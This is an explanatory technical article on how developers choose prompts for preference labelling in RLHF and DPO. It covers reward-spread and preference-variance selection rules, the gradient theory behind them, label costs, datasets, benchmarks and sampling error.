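# Choosing and ordering prompts for collecting language-model preference labels

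## How prompts, responses and labels fit together

Preference labelling is a stage in training large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. By this stage, a model has learned to predict text from an enormous corpus, and its developers have usually fine-tuned it on examples of good answers. The model then produces two responses to one prompt (a question or an instruction), and a person or another AI model judges which is better. Developers collect thousands of these judgments and train the model to give more responses like the preferred ones. This family of methods is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though the feedback now often comes from an AI model.

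Every label needs a prompt, and developers often have more prompts than they can afford to label. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, describes a contract of about $500,000 for human preference data as one of the smaller ones. So it matters which prompts developers label, in what order, and whether writing new ones would be better. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* that most research has focused on reward models and how to pair responses, rather than on prompts.

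### From prompt to trained model

The pipeline starts with a prompt pool, the set of candidate prompts from which a developer picks some for labelling. The policy then answers the chosen prompts. In reinforcement learning terms, the policy is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Each response is a random draw from that distribution, called a sample, so the policy can answer one prompt in many ways. Samples from the model in training are "on-policy". Lambert uses the word a little more loosely, for responses from the same family of models, and considers such data particularly important for effective training.

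A preference label records which of two responses a judge picked. The one picked is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response. According to *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024), every preference dataset contains at least a prompt, two responses and a record of which one was chosen. The chosen response need not be good, because the model can learn from a comparison of two wrong responses if one is less wrong.

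From here developers can take either of two routes. The older one fits a reward model, a model that learns from preference labels to give any response a numerical score. It rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses and r is the reward. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. A response whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is two points higher has an 88% chance. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters so that it assigns high probability to the labels they collected. They do this by minimising the average of −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) over all labelled pairs, where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. A reinforcement-learning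 algorithm then trains the policy to earn high rewards while keeping it close to the starting policy.

The newer route, direct preference optimization (DPO), does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same goal: as much reward as possible, minus a penalty of strength β for drifting away from a fixed reference policy π₀, usually a copy of the model from before preference training. That problem has an exact solution. The best policy π takes each response's probability under π₀, multiplies it by exp(r(x, y)/β), and divides by a sum Z(x) that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the same equation for the reward gives

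r(x, y) = β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) runs over every possible response, so computing it is hopeless in practice. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. The part that remains is the implicit reward:

r̂(x, y) = β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

It measures how much more likely the policy has made a response than the reference policy would. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward put in place of r, averaged (E) over the labelled pairs:

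L = −E[ log σ( r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) ) ]

Each training step pushes the policy towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one, and it pushes harder on pairs the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. At the first step, the policy and the reference are the same model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair gets the same weight. Because the implicit reward also changes during training, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, call it impractical for choosing prompts and use a fixed outside reward model instead.

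Like Z(x), any constant added to the reward of every response to a prompt cancels, so adding ten points to all of them changes no Bradley–Terry probability. Rafailov and colleagues therefore count two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a constant for each prompt. Preference labels determine how far apart two responses to the same prompt are, but not whether one prompt's responses are better overall than another's. A reward model's scores may still carry some information about this, since one network learns from all the prompts together, but the loss does not require it. This matters for prompt choice because any rule that compares reward levels between prompts relies on this untrained part of the score, while a rule that uses only differences within a prompt does not.

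### Five prompts

A small invented pool of prompts makes the selection rules easier to compare. The policy has answered each prompt five times, and a reward model has scored the answers. The last column applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the highest and lowest scores.

| | Prompt | Rewards of five samples | Predicted chance that the best beats the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Are you an AI?" | 3.0, 3.0, 3.1, 3.1, 3.2 | 55% |
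| B | "Explain a mortgage to a teenager" | 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 | 88% |
| C | "Fix it please", with nothing attached | −3, −1, 0, 2, 3 | 99.8% |
| D | An olympiad proof | −3, −3, −3, −2.9, −2.9 | 52% |
| E | A question about a friend's overdose | 2.5, 2.5, 2.6, 2.6, 2.6 | 52% |

Prompt A resembles Guo and colleagues' example of a prompt that offers little to learn from, because every answer is some version of "yes". B is an ordinary request that the policy handles with varying success. In C, the user has forgotten to attach anything, so the policy has to guess what "it" is or ask. The policy fails at D every time. It usually answers E well, but about one answer in 100 is dangerously wrong, and none of the five samples in the table is one of these.

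If the reward model is right about C, the label on C's best and worst samples is predictable, and paying for it would teach the reward model almost nothing. The policy might still learn a lot from training on the pair. The value of a label therefore depends partly on which of the two models it will be used to train.

### When to choose

A developer can choose prompts before any response exists, after sampling but before labelling, or after labelling.

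Before any responses are sampled, the only information available is the prompt's text. A rule can sort prompts by topic, or a language model can rate how clear or demanding they are. This takes little compute, but the text indicates only indirectly, at best, how this particular policy will answer.

After sampling, a selection rule can use the responses, such as how much their scores differ or how unsure the policy seems. Lee and colleagues (2026) describe such a loop for online DPO, where labelling and training alternate, in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They draw a batch of prompts, sample several responses to each, form candidate pairs, and send a selection of those pairs to the judge. Their active method first ranks prompts by the entropy of the policy's responses (roughly, how unpredictable they are) and then ranks pairs by the difference in implicit reward. In *Towards Optimality in Active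 Preference Learning* (2026), every prompt comes with two responses from the start, and the learner chooses which pairs to show to human annotators, one at a time.

A loop of this kind can select responses instead of prompts. For every prompt in its pool, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) generates responses with 30 different models, predicts a reward and an uncertainty for each response, and selects a pair for a judge to label. It retrains the reward model before the next batch. The method used to select the pair also affects the labeling cost. Most of the paper's methods need judgments on two responses per prompt. The one that looks for the true best and worst responses needs judgments on all 30, and another needs none because it assumes that the larger of two models wrote the better answer.

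After labelling, the developer can still choose which pairs to train on by filtering out those whose labels look unreliable or whose responses are too similar. Filtering may improve the trained model, and it saves computing time in training, but it doesn't reduce the cost of labelling.

Suppose a pool holds 10,000 prompts and, using invented prices, one sampled response costs $0.002 and one human label costs $1. Sampling five responses to every prompt costs $100, and labelling one pair for each of the 1,000 most promising prompts costs another $1,000, for a total of $1,100. A developer who picks the 1,000 prompts from their text alone needs only two samples for each and pays $1,004. One who samples two responses to every prompt, labels all 10,000 pairs and filters afterwards pays $10,040. Looking at the samples first therefore costs $96 more than choosing from the text, which is very little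 if it leads to better choices, and either method saves about $9,000 compared with labelling every prompt.

Most of that saving disappears if a model does the judging. At one cent per label, labelling the whole pool costs $100, or $140 including two samples per prompt. Sampling five responses per prompt and labelling only 1,000 prompts costs $110. The selection rule then saves only $30, so it is worth using only if it produces a better model.

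Published experiments do not always fit this scheme. Researchers often test a rule on a dataset that somebody labelled years before. If the rule doesn't use the labels, a developer could have applied it before paying for them. The case is harder when the reward model is also the judge. Xiao and colleagues sample five responses to a prompt, then label the one with the highest reward as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected. The same scores can then both rank the prompts and supply the labels, so dropping a prompt saves training time but no labelling money. The main experiments of Guo and colleagues work the same way. Such results bear on the cost of human labels only if the same prompts would also be useful with a human judge. Somebody also had to collect the preference labels used to train the reward model.

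### The datasets

Many of the experiments take their prompts from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which contains 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. Xiao and colleagues count a little over 61,000 prompts in the data they use. For each instruction, Cui, Yuan and colleagues picked four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models, and collected one response from each. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

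GPT-4 therefore made the labels, with no human judge involved. Guo and colleagues mistakenly describe the dataset's original labels as human annotations. They also present one of their main experiments as a way to cut the cost of human labelling, but the experiment measures GPT-4's judgments, and how far its results apply to people is an open question. The original responses also come from other models, so they are off-policy for almost anyone who trains on them. Many researchers keep only the prompts and sample new responses.

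People made the labels in HH-RLHF, the dataset the AI company Anthropic built for an early assistant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers write their own messages to a model and choose between two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, the workers picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The dataset has about 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

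The prompts in HH-RLHF reflect the people who wrote them. Early on, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data, and Anthropic's researchers vetted workers by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, without checking the accuracy of their labels. Crowdworkers and the researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, against 50% expected by chance, and choosing prompts well cannot do much to fix labels that are close to guesses. The low agreement may be partly due to how similar the paired responses are. Shen and colleagues found that the two responses in an HH-RLHF pair resemble each other much more often than those in an UltraFeedback pair, and they suspect that HH-RLHF's labels are noisier.

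WildChat is a source of real prompts and has no preference labels. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, offered free access to chatbots running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to share their conversations, and released just over a million of those conversations, in 68 languages. In a sample of English conversations, about 62% of opening prompts asked for help with writing or for creative writing, and under 7% concerned code. At least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.5% of user turns as toxic. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) draws on a later release, WildChat-4.8M, which runs to July 2025, and reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in that period. The study uses only the data from before September 2024, to avoid most of what it describes as non-conversational activity. A developer who samples at random from the raw release will include some of that activity.

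### The benchmarks

To find out whether a choice of prompts helped, researchers train a model on the selected prompts and compare it with one trained on other prompts. They mostly use two benchmarks for this comparison, and a language model is the judge in both.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, meant to represent what visitors typed into a public demo of an early chatbot called Alpaca. The model under test and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each one. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo then gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer, and the average of those probabilities is the win rate. The judge favors longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared the baseline model's normal answers with those it gave when told to be concise or verbose. The win rate against the normal answers was 22.9% for the concise answers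 and 64.3% for the verbose ones.

Their remedy is a regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result if both answers had been equally long. With that correction, the range shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The correction raised the rank correlation with its ranking of models from 0.94 to 0.98.

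Arena-Hard consists of 500 harder prompts. To build it, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*) started with 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, had GPT-4 Turbo rate them for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and drew two prompts from each of 250 well-rated topics. A judge, either GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 1.5 Pro, uses a five-point scale to compare each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4, then repeats the comparison with the order swapped. One evaluation costs about $20. Most of the prompts are well-defined technical problems, so training on prompts like D could matter more here than on AlpacaEval 2. Neither benchmark would be likely to detect that a model had become more dangerous on prompt E.

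Small differences on either benchmark are somewhat unreliable. With AlpacaEval 2's 805 questions, the choice of questions alone can shift a win rate near 35% by a point or two, and several published gains from prompt selection are no larger. UltraFeedback's own labels came from a GPT-4 model, and a closely related model judges AlpacaEval 2. When a model trains on those labels, a higher AlpacaEval 2 score could therefore partly mean that it has learned GPT-4's preferences.

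## Reward spread across sampled responses

Once the policy has answered every prompt in the pool a few times, a developer can rank the prompts by reward spread, which is how much the reward scores differ across the responses to one prompt. The usual argument is that a model learns little from a prompt whose responses are all about equally good. This is largely right for reinforcement learning. For DPO, the published proof relies on an assumption that does not hold in real training, and the experiments show gains of a point or two.

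### Three measures of spread

The reward gap is the highest reward among the sampled responses minus the lowest. Reward variance is the average squared distance of the rewards from the prompt's mean reward, which equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled responses. Both measures depend only on differences between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward changes neither.

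Preference variance (PVar), which Guo and colleagues introduced, converts each difference into a probability first. For two sampled responses, let p(y₁, y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) be the Bradley–Terry chance that the first beats the second. Then

PVar(x) = average over all pairs of ( p(y₁, y₂) − ½ )²

The mean is ½ because each pair appears in both orders and its two probabilities add up to one. Guo and colleagues estimate PVar from five responses per prompt, scored by a separate reward model.

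Take prompt B, the mortgage question, with rewards of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. Five responses make ten pairs. Four pairs differ by 0.5, three by 1, two by 1.5 and one by 2, which gives probabilities of 62%, 73%, 82% and 88%. Subtracting ½ from each, squaring and averaging over the ten pairs gives a PVar of 0.057. The same calculation for the other prompts gives:

| | Prompt | Reward gap | Reward variance | PVar |
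|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Are you an AI?" | 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.0009 |
| B | Mortgage explanation | 2 | 0.63 | 0.057 |
| C | "Fix it please", nothing attached | 6 | 5.7 | 0.17 |
| D | Olympiad proof | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |
| E | Friend's overdose | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

All three measures rank prompt C first, although its spread comes from a missing attachment. They rank D and E last, even though the policy fails at D every time and occasionally gives a dangerous response to E.

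When rewards are close together, PVar is about one eighth of the reward variance, so the two rank such prompts almost identically. They diverge when reward differences are large, because the sigmoid σ flattens out. A difference of 6 gives a 99.8% chance of winning, and increasing it to 12 adds only a fraction of a percentage point. Doubling all of C's rewards would quadruple its reward variance to 22.8, but its PVar, which cannot exceed 0.25 for any prompt, would rise only from 0.17 to 0.22.

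The cap matters most when one response's score is far from the rest. Suppose four responses score 3 and one scores −3, perhaps because the reward model scored it wrongly. The reward gap is 6, the same as C's, and the reward variance is 7.2, higher than C's. PVar is only 0.10, because six of the ten pairs are ties and the sigmoid limits how much the other four can contribute. PVar should therefore be less sensitive than the other measures to one badly scored response.

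Guo and colleagues give a different reason for preferring PVar. They point out that DPO depends on reward differences, and suggest that a prompt with high but very similar rewards could have high reward variance and low PVar. But similar rewards have low variance however high they are, because variance also depends only on differences. The two measures differ because PVar applies a sigmoid to those differences.

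The name "preference variance" can also be misleading, because PVar is high when the reward model confidently prefers one response in most pairs. If human judges split evenly over a prompt's responses and the reward model predicts this correctly, every predicted preference probability is near ½ and PVar is near zero. Guo and colleagues nevertheless suggest that high-PVar prompts often reflect human disagreement.

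### Why low spread slows reinforcement learning

Training moves a model's parameters along a gradient, the direction in which a small change most improves the training objective. The length of the gradient, called its norm, measures how strong the push is. When reinforcement learning maximises reward, the gradient for one prompt is

E[ ( r(x, y) − r̄(x) ) ∇log π(y|x) ]

Here E is an average over the policy's own responses, r̄(x) is the mean reward, and ∇log π(y|x) is the direction that makes response y more likely. Training makes responses that score above the prompt's average more likely and the others less likely. If all responses score about the same, training on that prompt barely changes the policy.

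*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for rewards between −1 and 1, the gradient norm for a prompt is at most 6Lγ times the cube root of the reward variance, where L is the response length and γ measures how strongly the network's outputs react to a change in its parameters. The mean reward doesn't appear in the bound, so a prompt the policy always fails has as weak a gradient as one it always gets right. Raising the learning rate doesn't help much, because it also enlarges the updates from every other prompt in the batch.

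They then looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation tasks, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the tasks, many prompts had low rewards and almost no spread. On NarrativeQA, a task of answering questions about passages of text, a prompt's initial reward spread had a correlation of 0.48 with how much reinforcement learning changed its mean reward. The correlation was 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning, which trains on reference answers and needs no spread.

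To rule out the possibility that the policy had just been unlucky and never sampled a good answer, Razin and colleagues built small classification tasks in which they could compute the exact gradient over every possible answer. Reinforcement learning still stalled on the inputs with low reward spread, while supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum reward on them.

The remedy was a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, which raised the final training reward on NarrativeQA from 0.10 to 0.54. Reference answers for 1% of the inputs were enough to get 96% of the reward that the full round produced. Low spread on a prompt therefore shows that reinforcement learning will be slow there, but not whether the model has anything left to learn from it. For example, prompts A and D both have almost no spread. The policy needs no help with A, but a few worked proofs might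 teach it a lot about D.

The later paper *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that low reward variance slows the whole training run, because a gradient that starts small does not grow quickly. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the average reward variance to the power −1/3, however accurate the reward model is. Even a reward model that ranks every response correctly can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives all the likely responses nearly the same score.

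Their main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with several reward models, and used another reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences. After one epoch (one pass through the prompts), initial reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the training reward and at 0.83 with the rise in the "true" reward. Both figures come from only a handful of reward models, with three runs for each. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with both rises, partly because the comparison included a perfectly accurate reward model built to have low variance. An average of variance and accuracy best predicted the rise in true reward, with a correlation of 0.94.

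High variance alone wasn't enough. In a second experiment with public reward models, the model that gave the highest variance for every policy also produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise as much.

These results compare reward models on the same prompts. Neither paper chose prompts by their spread, and the 2025 paper leaves data selection to future work. The results do support a modest version of the rule for reinforcement learning: with a reasonably accurate reward model, a prompt with no spread will contribute little to the next few training steps. If responses are graded pass or fail, these are the prompts where every sample passes or every sample fails.

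### The bound for DPO

Guo and colleagues carry the argument over to DPO. Their main theorem states that, for a single prompt,

norm of the DPO gradient ≤ K · PVar(x)^(1/3), with K = 8βLγ

In this theorem, the probabilities in PVar come from the policy's own implicit rewards. Guo and colleagues call this version online PVar.

The proof splits the pairs of responses into two groups, according to whether the predicted probability is within a threshold c of ½. If the probability were exactly ½ for every pair, their contributions would cancel on average, so the pairs within c of ½ can contribute at most an amount proportional to c. Each remaining pair can contribute a lot, but Chebyshev's inequality, a standard limit on how often a quantity strays far from its mean, caps the share of such pairs at PVar/c². The total is therefore at most proportional to c + PVar/c². Lowering c shrinks the first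 term but raises the second, and the bound is smallest at c = (2·PVar)^(1/3), where it is proportional to the cube root of PVar.

The bound scales with the cube root of PVar, so cutting PVar to an eighth only halves the bound. With the values in the table, B's PVar is about 65 times A's, but its bound is only about four times as high. γ also differs between prompts, so ranking prompts by PVar may not give the same order as ranking them by the bound.

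Guo and colleagues choose prompts by offline PVar, computed from a fixed reward model and the initial policy. A second theorem replaces online PVar in the bound with offline PVar plus three error terms. The first grows with the mismatch between the policy's implicit rewards and the reward model's scores, the second with the reward model's errors, and the third with how far the policy has moved from the initial policy.

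The first of these terms is large enough to make the bound uninformative. It is twice the largest gap between the policy's implicit reward and the reward model's score over all possible responses to the prompt. Before training, the implicit rewards are all zero, and one of B's responses has a reward of 3, so the term is at least 6. Shifting all of B's scores by a constant, which changes no preferences, can reduce it only to 2. PVar never exceeds 0.25, and to keep the term below that, the gap would have to be less than 0.125 on every response, including absurd ones. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the error terms to stay small, and cite their experiments as evidence that they do.

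### What the DPO gradient depends on

The main theorem has a deeper problem at the first training step, when online PVar is zero for every prompt. The theorem then implies that the gradient is also zero for every prompt and that DPO can never start, although in practice it does.

The gradient itself shows where the argument goes wrong. Take two responses, y₁ and y₂, sampled from the policy. Let p* be the true chance that the judge prefers y₁, and let p_θ be the chance that the policy's implicit rewards give to the same outcome. From the formula in Rafailov and colleagues, a label in favour of y₁ produces the gradient −β(1 − p_θ)(∇log π(y₁|x) − ∇log π(y₂|x)). A label in favour of y₂ produces +βp_θ times the same difference. The first happens with probability p* and the second with probability 1 − p*. Averaging them gives

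expected gradient = −β E[ (p* − p_θ)( ∇log π(y₁|x) − ∇log π(y₂|x) ) ]

The weight on each pair is p* − p_θ, the difference between the judge's preference and what the policy has learned so far. At the first step p_θ is ½ everywhere, so the weight is p* − ½, which is zero only if the judge has no preference.

In the proof, Guo and colleagues treat the chosen and rejected responses as independent draws from the policy. The chosen response is then no more likely to be the better one than the rejected one, as if every pair were labelled by a coin flip. Setting p* = ½ in the formula above gives exactly the gradient they analyse. The theorem is correct for coin-flip labels, from which a policy with no preferences would have nothing to learn, but it does not bound the gradient that real labels produce.

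The original intuition roughly holds for the first step. The weight is then p* − ½, so the expected gradient must be small if the judge's true probabilities are all near ½, and a good reward model can estimate those probabilities. For the best and worst responses, the weight would be about 0.05 on prompt A and about 0.50 on prompt C.

But this describes an average over labels. A judge labels each pair once, and the policy then gets a full-strength update towards whichever response won. On low-spread prompts, those updates point in nearly random directions and cancel only across many labels. If the reward model does the labelling, as in Guo and colleagues' main experiments, the direction isn't random, because the reward model always picks the response with the higher score. This makes p* effectively 1, so the weight at the first step is ½ for both A and C. The update may still be small for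 A, because two versions of "yes" are so similar, but two failed olympiad proofs can differ in almost every word, and DPO will push the policy strongly from one towards the other over a reward difference of 0.1.

Spread matters less as training goes on. If the judge prefers B's best response to its worst 88% of the time, the weight on that pair starts at 0.38 and falls to zero once the policy also predicts 88%, while the reward gap computed before training stays at 2. A pair in which the judge prefers one response 60% of the time (p* = 0.6) has a much smaller true difference, but its weight is 0.3 if the policy currently gives that preference a 30% chance.

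Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, built a selection rule on this idea. Earlier methods gave conflicting advice. Some, including eva, which has a model rewrite promising prompts into new ones, favour pairs that a reward model scores far apart. Others favour pairs whose implicit rewards are close together. Huang and colleagues subtract one from the other:

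value of a pair = | r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) | − | r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂) |

The result is the part of the target difference that the policy has not yet learned. Before training, DPO's implicit rewards would make the second term zero, so the method uses the implicit reward from SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy. This reward is proportional to the average log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of one).

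They scored pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts and trained on the top 40%, about 24,000 pairs. Compared with training on a random 40%, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for another. Selecting by the full formula also beat selecting by either half alone. The gains are larger than most from selecting by spread, but the rule selects pairs, so much of its effect may come from the choice of responses rather than prompts.

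A large gradient isn't always useful. In one of their examples, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the policy's implicit reward favoured the correct answer by 5.5. Selecting pairs by how much the policy has left to learn would give this pair a value of 11.7, nearly seven times the average under that rule, and training on it would teach the policy a mistake. The absolute values in the formula reduce the pair's value to 0.7, below the formula's average of about 1.3. A bound on gradient size can't separate useful pairs from mislabelled ones like this, because it doesn't depend on whether the label is right.

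The same gradient argument can also support picking pairs with little spread. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) point out that among pairs the model already ranks correctly, the weight in the DPO gradient is largest when the two implicit rewards are nearly equal. They therefore keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit gap, measured with a different model that has already been through preference training. For such a model, the implicit gap behaves much like an ordinary reward gap, so this rule is close to the opposite of Guo and colleagues' rule. It also beat random selection, by 0.9 to 1.3 points of length-controlled win rate on each of four datasets. Both results could be real, since Guo and colleagues' rule selects prompts and this one selects existing pairs. But the gradient argument fits both rules, so it doesn't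 help a developer choose between them.

### Experiments with high-PVar prompts

Guo and colleagues tested their rule by splitting prompt pools by PVar. They trained one model on the top half, one on the bottom half and one on a random half. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Model and prompts | Top half | Random half | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
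| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

The top half beats the random half by 1.9 points on average, with a range from 0.2 to 3.4. Guo and colleagues put the standard error of their scores at 1 to 2 points and report no repeated training runs, so no single row is convincing. The direction is more persuasive. The top half also came first in all four comparisons on Arena-Hard, and again in every comparison when they repeated the experiment with a smaller β. (One row of Arena-Hard scores is identical in both experiments, which looks like a copying error.)

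The bottom half did better than the theory suggests. With the smaller β, it matched or beat the random half on AlpacaEval 2 in three of four cases, even though about half the prompts in a random half have high PVar. That should be rare if the model learned almost nothing from low-PVar prompts.

Guo and colleagues set out to test whether PVar correlates with gradient size, but they never measured gradients. They show that the training loss falls faster and further on the top half. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs differ more in quality and so should be easier for a model to tell apart, whatever the size of the gradients.

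Guo and colleagues also compared PVar with the reward gap. On prompts from HH-RLHF and from WebGPT, a set of about 20,000 factual questions, they trained on the half of the prompts that ranked highest by each measure, using reward models with 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters. PVar did better in all six comparisons. Its lead in length-controlled win rate averaged 0.5 points with the largest reward model, 1.9 with the middle one and 1.0 with the smallest. They write that the lead widens significantly with the smallest and least reliable model, but in their results it was widest with the middle one.

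Another comparison in the same results suggests they are noisy. On HH-RLHF, with the two larger reward models, the half of prompts with the highest reward gap produced a slightly worse model than the half with the lowest PVar. The two measures agree about most prompts, so if spread had a large and reliable effect, the high-gap half should have clearly beaten the low-PVar half.

Guo and colleagues claim that selecting prompts by PVar can reduce labelling costs. Using UltraFeedback's original response pairs and GPT-4 labels, they trained one Llama model on the 10% of prompts with the highest PVar and another on all of them. The length-controlled win rates were 34.3% and 32.5% respectively, compared with 24.8% before this training. They used the spread of Llama's own responses to select pairs that Llama hadn't written, and neither theorem covers that use.

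The experiment also lacks a random 10% for comparison. Qi and colleagues ran that comparison with a different Llama model and a different judge. Their model scored 2.6 before training, 17.5 after training on a random 10% of the UltraFeedback pairs, and 18.4 after training on the full dataset. On Skywork, another set of AI-labelled pairs, it scored 19.6 with a random 10% and 18.1 with the full dataset. Guo and colleagues may therefore have been able to achieve most of their gain with a random tenth of the labels, without computing PVar.

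## Estimating a prompt's value before paying for labels

Ranking prompts by reward spread requires a reward model, which is trained on many paid labels. A developer without one has to either buy a first batch of labels for prompts chosen some other way or use a public reward model, which reflects the judgments of whoever labelled its training data.

The rule can still be useful, because ranking prompts is easier than judging responses. The reward model only has to give different scores to responses that differ in quality. It can score the worse response higher, because the judge will decide which is better. The rule fails when the reward model gives such responses similar scores. For example, it might score a correct mortgage explanation about the same as one with a mistake in the interest calculation. The spread would then look small, so the developer would drop the prompt and never collect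 the label that could have corrected the reward model.

An estimate of spread can also be wrong because it uses too few samples, or because the policy has changed since the developer took them. Taking more samples reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct a faulty reward model or make samples from an old policy represent the new one. Guo and colleagues' second theorem has no term for the error in estimating PVar from only five responses.

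### How often samples agree

Sampling error is easiest to calculate when a program grades each response, such as to a maths problem with a known answer, as pass (1) or fail (0). If the policy passes with probability p, the reward variance is p(1 − p). It peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5, falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9, and is zero if the policy always passes or always fails.

The chance that n independent samples all get the same grade is

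pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

If the policy succeeds on a prompt with probability p, the chance that five samples all succeed or all fail is 6% at p = 0.5 and 59% at p = 0.9. So when the policy fails a prompt one time in ten, five samples will usually show no failures, and the estimated variance will be zero.

GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average, so the policy learns nothing from a group whose responses all get the same grade. *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) shows that in standard GRPO every mixed group carries the same total weight (as a sum of squares), whether one response in eight passes or four do. A prompt's expected weight therefore depends on its chance of producing a mixed group, which varies less with the pass rate p than the variance p(1 − p) does. With eight samples, a prompt at p = 0.2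 has 84% of the expected weight of one at p = 0.5, but only 64% of its variance. On this measure, avoiding prompts with pass rates near 0 or 1 matters more than finding prompts at exactly 0.5.

An estimate of 0.5 can also mean that the developer knows nothing about the prompt. If every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average is 0.5, but the chance that five samples agree is about 33%, compared with 6% when the success rate is exactly 0.5. Sha and colleagues therefore average the formula over the success rates that are still possible given the evidence. This favours the prompt with more evidence when two prompts have the same estimated success rate.

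### Why the top of the ranking disappoints

Suppose a pool has 1,000 checkable prompts. The policy passes 900 of them 90% of the time and the other 100 half the time. The developer samples five responses to each and ranks the prompts by estimated variance. With five pass-or-fail results, the usual estimate can only be 0, 0.2 or 0.3, and 0.3 means the responses split three to two.

About 63 of the 100 evenly balanced prompts get the top score. Only 8% of the 900 easy prompts do, but that adds another 73. More than half of the top group are therefore easy prompts on which the policy happened to fail two or three times. The group's true variance averages 0.16, well below the estimated 0.3. The pool's average is 0.11, so the ranking has helped, but by much less than the estimates suggest.

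This effect is called the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its size in systems that repeatedly keep the best-measured of several candidate changes. The winner's expected true lead over the average is its measured lead multiplied by h², the share of the variation in the measurements that comes from real differences. If half the variation is noise, half the lead should disappear on a second measurement. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, note that the bias grows with sampling noise and with the selection threshold. Keeping the top 10% of prompts by PVar, as Guo and colleagues did in one experiment, should therefore favour lucky estimates more than keeping the top half.

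A common remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the group's average. *SAGE* (2026), a method for improving the wording of prompts, pulls noisier estimates further. If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage makes them more realistic but leaves the ranking unchanged. It can change the ranking when some estimates are noisier than others, such as when some prompts have two samples and others have fifty. Taking new samples for the top-ranked prompts is a more direct remedy, because the new results aren't affected by the luck that put those prompts at the top.

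### Scores that go out of date

As the policy improves, prompts it always failed start to produce mixed results, and prompts with mixed results become easy. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026) criticises earlier predictors for treating each prompt's success rate as fixed and discounting old evidence only by a rule of thumb. It tracks the changing rates with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, and predicted success rates more accurately than MoPPS, one of the earlier predictors it criticises.

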